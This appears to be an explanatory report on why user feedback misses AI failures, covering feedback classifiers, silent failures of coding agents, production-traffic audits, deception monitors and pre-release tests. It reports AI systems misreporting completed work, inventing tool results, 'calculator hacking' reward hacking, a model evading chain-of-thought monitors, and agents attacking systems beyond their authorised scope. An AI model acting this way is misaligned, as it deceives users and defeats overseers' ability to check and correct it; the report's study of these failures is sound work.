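Many users who never click a rating button still react in their next message, for example by thanking the chatbot or complaining. Chatterji and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, had GPT-5 look for such reactions in a sample of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. It labelled each interaction Good, Bad or Unknown. Good interactions were about three times as common as Bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025.

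If the ratio of Good to Bad interactions rises from three to four, the Bad share of those with a clear verdict falls from 25% to 20%. ChatGPT may have made fewer mistakes, or users may have noticed a smaller share of them, and the classifier can't distinguish between the two.

The classifier is also a poor measure of satisfaction. Chatterji and colleagues compared its labels with people's labels on 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. They measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.14 between the classifier and the majority of the human labellers, and only 0.20 between one person and another. The human labellers never saw ChatGPT's answers, partly because judging them can require an expert, so the comparison did not test whether the answers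 were correct.

After a thumbs up, the classifier was 9.5 times as likely to label the next message Good as Bad, but after a thumbs down it was about equally likely to choose either label. It therefore often missed dissatisfaction that the user had already expressed.

The ratio of Good to Bad ratings also varied by subject. It was above seven for conversations about users' feelings and other self-expression, 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. Users can often see errors in the last two, because code crashes and pictures look wrong. A company that used these ratios to decide what to improve might therefore focus on subjects where users already catch errors and neglect those where errors go unnoticed.

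Nam and colleagues had a language model score the sentiment of the Google developers' messages. About 7% were negative, 1% were positive and 75% were neutral. The rest opened a conversation, so they had no earlier answer to react to. The positive and negative messages gave a signal on about 8% of exchanges, 13 times as many as the buttons did. The model's labels matched those of two human judges on 75% of the messages the judges checked. But Nam and colleagues warn that a user may be satisfied with an answer that is "plausible but subtly incorrect", a problem that a better classifier would not solve.

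### How many failures draw no complaint

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to count the failures that leave no sign in the user's messages. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat and found some kind of failure in 63% of them. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failures, while 12% were visible in the user's messages and 9% were mixed. A company that looked only for complaints and corrections would therefore miss most of the failures.

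The 79% is the share of failures without an overt sign from the user, not the share that users missed. Some users may have noticed the problem and left, and in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so they had no later message in which to complain. Among the longer conversations, the share without an overt sign was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also define failure broadly, including answers that address a different goal from the one the user had in mind.

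The labels may be less reliable than the 94% agreement between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 suggests, because both models worked from the same short summary of each conversation. When they read the conversations themselves, they agreed on 86%.

The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the original questions. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is encouraging. The vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that follows almost entirely from the design, because no user read the new answers and so none could object to them.

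Developers have interpreted users' silence in opposite ways. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) treats quitting the conversation as a sign that the last answer was probably poor. That may be reasonable for a chatbot people talk to for company. But someone who asks one factual question will leave after a correct answer or a wrong answer they believe, and often after a wrong answer they don't believe.

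### Training on users' reactions

Companies could also train their models on these reactions, in which case the errors users miss would affect the next model as well as the developers' metrics. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports extracting more than 170,000 pieces of feedback from conversations and using them successfully in training.

*WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found no explicit feedback in about 82% and negative feedback in 17%, leaving about 1% for praise. Some of the complaints were unjustified, such as those about a model correctly refusing a sensitive request.

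Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found far more feedback in the same collection. In 34 conversations they labelled by hand, 30 of the users' second messages contained feedback. They counted rephrased requests and requests for more detail as feedback, which may explain most of the difference. They also found that simply rewarding answers that drew praise could make a model worse. Some users had praised the model for going along with an inappropriate request. When they also used what the complaints asked for, results improved on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

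Ratings and usage data can't include complaints about errors that nobody noticed. If a user thanks the chatbot for a false answer, training on that reaction rewards the false answer.

### Accepted and retained code

The acceptance rate of GitHub Copilot, a code completion tool, is the share of its suggestions that programmers accept. GitHub includes this rate in the dashboard it offers to companies that use Copilot. LeadDev's *The rise – and looming fall – of acceptance rate* (2025) described acceptance rate as the de facto measure of how well coding assistants work, though people had begun to question it.

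GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, according to its post *The road to better completions*. It now also counts the accepted characters that stay in the code. For a newer model, it reports a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more accepted and retained characters.

Retention is a better measure than acceptance because it can reflect errors that programmers find after accepting a suggestion, but it can't reflect defects that nobody finds. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, a participant who accepted the billing function and missed its handling of refunds would have had acceptance and retention rates of 100%. The share of code that survived in the session logs was a poor measure of detection for the same reason.

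Training a model on a measure of usefulness may also produce unintended behavior. GitHub reports that an early version of its training rewarded longer suggestions too much, so the model added too many comments to the code.

### Return visits and support tickets

Users who return to a product presumably find it useful, but they may also return because they haven't noticed its errors. Nam and colleagues compared the average sentiment of the Google developers' messages over four weeks with whether they used the assistant again in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so sentiment explained only about 2% of the variation in who returned. Even complaints in the chat were therefore a weak guide to who would leave, and users who missed every error would have less reason still to do so.

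A support ticket contains more information than a rating, because the user can describe what went wrong. But users file one only if they notice the error, realise that the AI caused it and think it worth reporting. Someone who finds a wrong figure in a report months later may not remember where it came from.

The person who finds an error may not be a user. When an opposing lawyer finds an invented case in a brief, the lawyer tells the court, and the company whose chatbot invented it may never find out. Its records may show only that a user asked for help with a brief, received one and came back the following week. Like the lawyer, reviewers, clients and other third parties have no way to rate the output in the chatbot.

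### Completed tasks

Coding agents can work for a long time without the user, so companies often track whether they finish. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) compared this measure with whether the work was correct. The tasks were 50 real bugs from five Python projects, each with tests that a correct fix should pass. Four models attempted each task five times, for a total of 1,000 runs, and another 750 runs tested ways of prompting the agents.

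Mehta counted a task as a "silent semantic failure" when the agent submitted a patch (a proposed change to the code) in all five runs and none of the patches passed.

| | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that submitted a patch | 97% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Runs whose patch passed the tests | 65% | 50% | 44% | 18% |
| Tasks with five patches submitted and none correct (of 50) | 7 | 4 | 19 | 33 |
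| Share of the model's failed runs that came from these tasks | 40% | 16% | 68% | 80% |

Gemini solved more tasks than GPT-5, although GPT-5 looked perfect and Gemini looked worst when judged by how many tasks they completed, correctly or not. Many of Gemini's failures were visible because it ran out of steps without submitting anything.

Comparing several runs of the same task would not have exposed most of these failures either. For almost every task, either all five of a model's runs solved it or none did. In one case, a program for astronomers was wrongly converting some of its users' data into a different type, and the correct fix was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude added a warning and left the conversion in place, and GPT-5 misread the bug in the same way. Someone who saw the same fix in all five runs might have taken that as a sign that it was right.

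Mehta also gave the agents ten bugs that had already been fixed, so the right response was to change nothing. The agents edited the correct code anyway in 60% to 90% of these runs, depending on the model. A count of completed tasks would include all these needless edits.

Companies can monitor some things that don't depend on the user's judgement, such as the length of a run. Shorter runs were slightly more likely to be silent failures (a correlation of −0.26). Run length might help a company decide which runs to examine, but the correlation is too weak to identify the wrong patches.

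The study is limited because its models are no longer the newest, its tasks were all in one programming language, and all four models used the same simple agent software. Also, if a task's tests wrongly rejected correct fixes, all five runs would fail and the task would count as a silent semantic failure. Eight of the 50 tasks went unsolved by every model in every run, and faulty tests could explain some of those. They couldn't explain the whole gap between the models, because every model faced the same tests.

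### When the worse product looks better

Suppose two products each produce 10,000 outputs, and users report one in ten of the errors they catch. Product A makes more errors than Product B, but its errors are easier to spot, and users catch most of them.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 4% |
| Errors | 500 | 400 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 25% |
| Errors users catch | 300 | 100 |
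| Errors users miss | 200 | 300 |
| Reports | 30 | 10 |

Judged by reports, B looks three times better than A, but it leaves 50% more errors in users' work. The rule behind the table is

reports = outputs × error rate × detection rate × reporting rate

missed errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The reports therefore fall when the detection rate falls, while the missed errors rise.

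The developer of B can't estimate missed errors by multiplying the number of reports by a fixed number, because A has about seven missed errors per report and B has 30. If B's developer assumed that its users caught 60% of errors, as A's do, the 10 reports would imply that users caught 100 of about 167 errors and missed only about 67, when they actually missed 300.

Suppose users catch 300 of product A's 500 errors and 100 of product B's 400. If a caught error wastes five minutes and a missed one wastes an hour, A's users lose 300 × 5 + 200 × 60 = 13,500 minutes, and B's users lose 100 × 5 + 300 × 60 = 18,500 minutes. Although B makes fewer errors, it is worse whenever a missed error wastes more than twice as much time as a caught one. That is likely for a court filing or a billing system, but perhaps not for a list of birthday ideas.

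In experiments by Wen and colleagues, people detected a smaller share of the models' wrong answers after training had made those answers more convincing. Similarly, a developer would see complaints drop after releasing a new version of its product that replaced obvious errors with plausible ones.

### Faults that show up only in pooled data

Complaints from thousands of users who each vaguely sense that the answers have got worse can add up to strong evidence of a problem, even if no single user can prove it. Anthropic's experience in 2025 supports this.

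Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that ran its Claude models:

- From 5 August, the company's software sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. This affected 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model at first. After a routine change on 29 August, it affected 16% in the worst hour.
- From 25 August, an error in the way some servers chose the next word occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code.
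- Another change deployed around the same time exposed a bug that sometimes removed the most likely next word from the options.

Users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback, but they became more frequent and persistent, and it opened an investigation in late August. Its own evaluations had missed the problem that users noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

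Users could see some of these failures without checking a source, such as a Thai word in an English answer. Others were harder to recognise, and a user couldn't have known from one weak answer whether a fault had caused it. But users could compare the answers with those the same product had given them a few weeks earlier. The software also tended to keep sending a user's follow-up messages to the wrong servers, so some people got several poor answers in a row. Because quality dropped suddenly, many of the people affected could notice a change even if they couldn't say what it was.

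With enough ratings, developers can detect a fault even if very few affected users complain. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day and users mark down 0.3% of them, or 30,000. Chance alone would typically make that total vary by about 170 a day (the square root of 30,000). If a fault spoils 0.8% of the answers, or 80,000, and leads users to mark down an extra 1% of those, the 800 additional negative ratings would stand out clearly.

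The total would also vary for other reasons, such as weekends, new features and bad publicity. If it usually moved by 5%, or 1,500 ratings, the extra 800 would be hard to see. Anthropic had a similar difficulty in early August. If the spoiled answers were fluent and wrong, so that users marked down only one in a thousand, chance variation alone would hide the 80 extra ratings.

An error rate that has stayed the same since launch is even harder to detect from ratings and usage data. If a chatbot has always invented 2% of its references, complaints don't rise, and the few that users make are already part of the normal total. More data would make that total more precise, but the total would still include only the errors users noticed.

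Pooled data could expose some failures that nobody recognised at the time, if the consequences later appear in the same product. Suppose a company gives half of its programmers one model and half another, and 2% of the functions from the first model need repair within a month, compared with 3% from the second. Over 100,000 functions each, that is 2,000 repairs against 3,000, a gap far too large to be chance. The company could find this difference without any programmer comparing the two models, but it would need to follow the code for a month and distinguish repairs from ordinary changes.

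That is possible for a coding tool that stays connected to the project, but much harder for a chatbot whose users copy the answer and leave. Privacy rules can also restrict what a company may examine. Anthropic's engineers had limited access to conversations that users had not reported as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

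## Other ways hidden failures reach developers

Complaints and usage data contain little information about errors that users miss, but developers can learn of those errors in other ways. Errors cost people money, and some economists would expect the company responsible to end up bearing the losses. Developers can also look for errors themselves, and outsiders sometimes find them first.

### The market argument

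Applied to AI, the argument that markets correct hidden failures has four premises:

1. The failure eventually causes a loss that somebody notices.
2. Somebody traces the loss to the AI.
3. The customer complains or leaves.
4. The developer removes the cause of the failure and not merely its visible signs.

The economists Klein and Leffler (1981) defended a general version in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They argued that repeat business can make companies keep their promises about quality even if no court can enforce them. A company that cheats loses future sales, so honesty pays as long as those sales are worth more than the savings from cheating.

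This works only if customers discover poor quality after they buy. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, describe goods whose quality buyers can't judge even after buying them. Someone who has had an appendix removed feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased. Similarly, a user who files a wrong answer and never hears of it again doesn't find out that it was wrong.

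The premises also compound, because a failure must satisfy all of them to reach the developer this way. Suppose that 80% of hidden failures cause a loss that somebody notices, that people trace 80% of those losses to the AI, and that 80% of the customers concerned then complain or leave. The developer would learn of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the failures. If each share were 20%, it would learn of 0.8%.

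One well-documented complaint can lead a developer to repair a fault that affects thousands of people. Developers therefore don't need to hear about every failure, as long as the complaints are a fair sample of the failures. But obvious failures are much more likely to produce complaints, so developers will tend to repair those.

### From a loss to a lost customer

Some hidden failures cause losses that people notice. The user whose database fix had failed found out on restarting the server, and more than half of the employees in the KPMG and Melbourne survey said they had made mistakes by relying on AI too much. Other failures cause no loss that anyone notices. Publishers had taken no action on nearly all of the medical papers in which Topaz's team found fabricated references. Errors that harm no one need no correction, but some harm people who never learn the cause, such as a patient who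 recovers slowly after bad advice.

Tracing a loss to a particular product is often impossible. Most of the American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database don't name the AI tool, even though a judge looked into every filing. People who used the AI tool themselves can more easily name it. For example, Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs).

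Even customers who notice errors often stay. About half of the respondents in the German-language survey said that hallucinations had not changed their trust. OpenAI does learn from one form of leaving, which is switching between models within its product. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a software router chooses which model answers each question, and it learns partly from these switches and from which answers users prefer. Someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to switch. The router also learns from measured correctness, the only one of these signals that could reflect an error the user missed.

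### Audits of real conversations

Developers can get such measurements without relying on users by having software grade a sample of answers. OpenAI did this in two ways for GPT-5. A model with web access looked for factual errors in answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. A monitor also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and flagged answers that misrepresented that reasoning or the model's actions. The second column of the table comes from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

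| Model | Answers with a major false claim | Answers flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.6% | – |
| GPT-5, fast version | 11.6% | – |
| o3 (reasoning model) | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.8% | 2.1% |

These audits found errors whether or not a user had complained. They may also have found errors that people would have missed. Human checkers who judged the same claims agreed with the software 75% of the time. When OpenAI looked into the disagreements, it found that the software tended to identify more errors correctly.

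The deception monitor also makes mistakes. In OpenAI's own test set, 81% of its flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive answers. If both rates held in real use, the monitor would flag 21 of every 1,000 GPT-5 answers, 17 of them correctly, and miss about three deceptive ones. But the share of correct flags falls when deception is rarer than in the test set, as happened with the reference-checking software.

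A larger audit covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had a model grade the last answer in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These are the rates most relevant to hidden failures, per 100,000 answers:

| What the model did | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
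|---|---|---|
| Presented information as true when its reasoning indicated otherwise | 268 | 322 |
| Claimed to have completed a task or answered a question when it hadn't | 256 | 259 |
| Presented uncertain information as certain | 244 | 247 |
| Misstated or invented the results of a tool | 65 | 207 |
| Used its web tool as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 35 |

Together, these rows cover at most 1.1% of GPT-5.4's answers. That is much lower than the rates of major false claims in the earlier audit, partly because a model's reasoning may show no sign that its answer is wrong. For example, an answer that cites an invented case doesn't count as fabrication here if the model's reasoning treats the case as real.

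Audits like this estimate how many failures occur, including those users don't report. OpenAI could estimate a detection rate by counting how many of the flagged answers users objected to, but Williams and colleagues report only how often the misbehaviour occurred. Their sample also excludes business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, software built on OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files, so it leaves out much of the work in which a hidden failure would do the most damage.

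### The search that was a calculation

The case in the last row of the table began with GPT-5.1, which entered ChatGPT in November 2025. The model sometimes used its web tool to do arithmetic and behaved as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" and class it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing the intended work. Users would have had trouble noticing, because the arithmetic could be right even though the model had not done the research.

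Williams and colleagues then tested whether OpenAI could have found the fault before release, by a method they call deployment simulation:

1. They took real conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. They had the new model write the next answer.
3. Software searched these answers for new kinds of misbehaviour and counted the known kinds.
4. After the release, they repeated the count on real conversations and compared the results.

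The simulation, applied to GPT-5.1 in retrospect, would have exposed calculator hacking before any customer saw it, though this is only one case and a fairly common fault. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time.

Developers do not always remove a fault they know about. OpenAI added calculator hacking to the deception tests it ran on GPT-5.4 before release, yet the rate in real use was three times as high as for GPT-5.2. The simulation had predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the true figure was 35.2, which Williams and colleagues attribute to differences between the simulated and real environments. The fault remained rare, at about one answer in 2,800. Invented legal citations also became more common again with GPT-5.1 in the test by Liu, Stammbach and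 Henderson.

Audits can also miss very rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at all in a sample of 1 million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000

or about 10%. This matters for catastrophes more than for invented references, which are common enough to fill a sample. For those, the limit is whether the grader recognises them.

Graders that look for deception depend on models reasoning candidly, which may not last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better overall, so a low flag rate could partly reflect better behavior and partly a weaker monitor.

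### Tests before release

Before a release, developers can also give a model tasks designed to tempt it into a false report. For GPT-5, OpenAI first trained the model on tasks that it couldn't complete, for example because a tool was broken, and rewarded it for admitting this. It then measured how often the model deceived the user in similar situations:

| Situation | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning version |
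|---|---|---|
| A coding task with an obstacle that the model couldn't remove | 47% | 17% |
| A web task with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| A question about an image that was missing | 87% | 9% |

This is good evidence that developers can remove a cause of hidden failures. Earlier training had probably rewarded confident answers to impossible questions, and the new training rewarded admissions instead. But the tests resemble the training, so they can't show how far the honesty extends. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, got a different result in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs when its instructions included a goal, and in 21% when they stressed the goal strongly. The rates for o3 were 0% and 1%, although o3 was more deceptive in Apollo's other tests.

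How a developer chooses its test cases affects which errors it can find. OpenAI tested Astra's factual accuracy on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported an error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported error. The test counts every error in the new answer, so it can include some that users overlooked. However, it excludes conversations in which the user noticed nothing wrong.

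OpenAI also compared the two models on coding tasks chosen because they make a model likely to misreport its work. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra. When the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. These ratios suggest progress, but the tasks were unusual, so the ratios don't show how many false reports reach customers.

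Tests can stop a release before any customer uses the model. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. That is a fault in how a model acts, and OpenAI might be less willing to delay a product over an occasional invented reference.

### What outsiders find

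Sometimes the people harmed by a failure discover it before the developer does. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed the July 2026 attack on its systems before OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried it out. The incident involved agents' actions rather than false text given to a user, so it is weak evidence about hidden failures in answers. Seetharaman, a Reuters journalist, reported that OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks in response. OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and built a test that gives models the same temptation to attack systems outside their task. In the hardest cases, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did.

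Outside researchers can also publish comparisons that let customers avoid a product without having noticed its failures themselves. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) gave seven models 120 software tasks, each in Chinese and English. The models responded deceptively in 50% of one type of task and 64% of the other. The rates were 3% and 0% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 2.5% and 44% for GPT-5.5. A company choosing a coding assistant could learn more from these figures than from its programmers' complaints, provided its own work resembles the test. Outside tests also work only if the model doesn't cheat on them, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes one that did.

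Outsiders generally can't audit real conversations because they are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested public conversations as a substitute in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They had five OpenAI models write new answers to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. The predicted rates were typically within a factor of three of the real ones, and the method detected calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use.

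But for six kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers linked to agents, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Those six include invented facts, concealed uncertainty, and false claims about tools or completed work. So outsiders are worst at estimating the failures that users are least likely to notice. Sheahan and Carroll needed private data from OpenAI, where they work, to discover this.

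### Who pays for an invention

In the court cases described earlier, judges penalized lawyers and litigants, but none ordered an AI company to pay for the invented material. Realtid's *OpenAI slår ifrån sig* reports that a judge in San Francisco fined a leading partner of a law firm over a subordinate's invented citations, so responsibility moved up within the firm but did not extend to the AI company. Court records show who paid a fine but not whether the firm then cancelled its contract with the AI company, so they can't show whether the developer lost any income.

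A pending lawsuit by the insurer Nippon Life could make OpenAI pay over a user's reliance on ChatGPT. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon in 2024 and later wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her that she couldn't. According to Nippon's complaint, she then asked ChatGPT whether she was being "gaslighted", took its answer as confirmation, fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write her court papers. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) reports that Nippon attributes at least 44 filings to ChatGPT, one of which cites an invented case, *Carr v. Gateway*.

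Nippon, a downstream third party, didn't use the chatbot and had no subscription to cancel, so it complained by suing OpenAI. It seeks $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. Its loss came mostly from answering the filings, an expense a company bears even if it spots an invented case.

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney*, 2026). It also points out that users agree not to rely on the service in place of professional advice. Nippon replies that a manufacturer is responsible for its tools. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, finds OpenAI's position inconsistent because the company praises ChatGPT for helping people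 without lawyers while denying that it can have the knowledge or intent that liability requires. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

A victory for Nippon might not make developers pay for invented citations. Nippon claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement, helped Dela Torre abuse the legal process and practised law without a licence. All three claims could succeed even if every citation had been real. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* similarly argues that the underlying failure was the product's design, which had nothing to make it refuse to give legal advice, rather than hallucination.

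The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance’s U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI prohibited people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice or to draft court documents. The rule may make it easier for OpenAI to argue that a user who cites an invented case in court is at fault, but it doesn't make the model invent fewer cases.

A developer's share of the losses affects which repairs it has a financial reason to make. Suppose that a model's invented citations cost other people $5 million a year and that preventing them would cost $1 million a year. The repair is worthwhile for society, but a developer that bears only 2% of the losses would save $100,000 a year, which wouldn't justify the repair by itself. The developer would have to bear 20% to break even.

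Developers reduce errors without being penalized for them. OpenAI presented fewer hallucinations as one of GPT-5's main improvements, so it apparently expects customers to value accuracy even when they can't judge each answer. Competition over published error rates could therefore put some pressure on developers to reduce errors that users don't notice and so can't complain about. This would work better if outsiders could check the rates, but only the developer can see the data behind those for real conversations.
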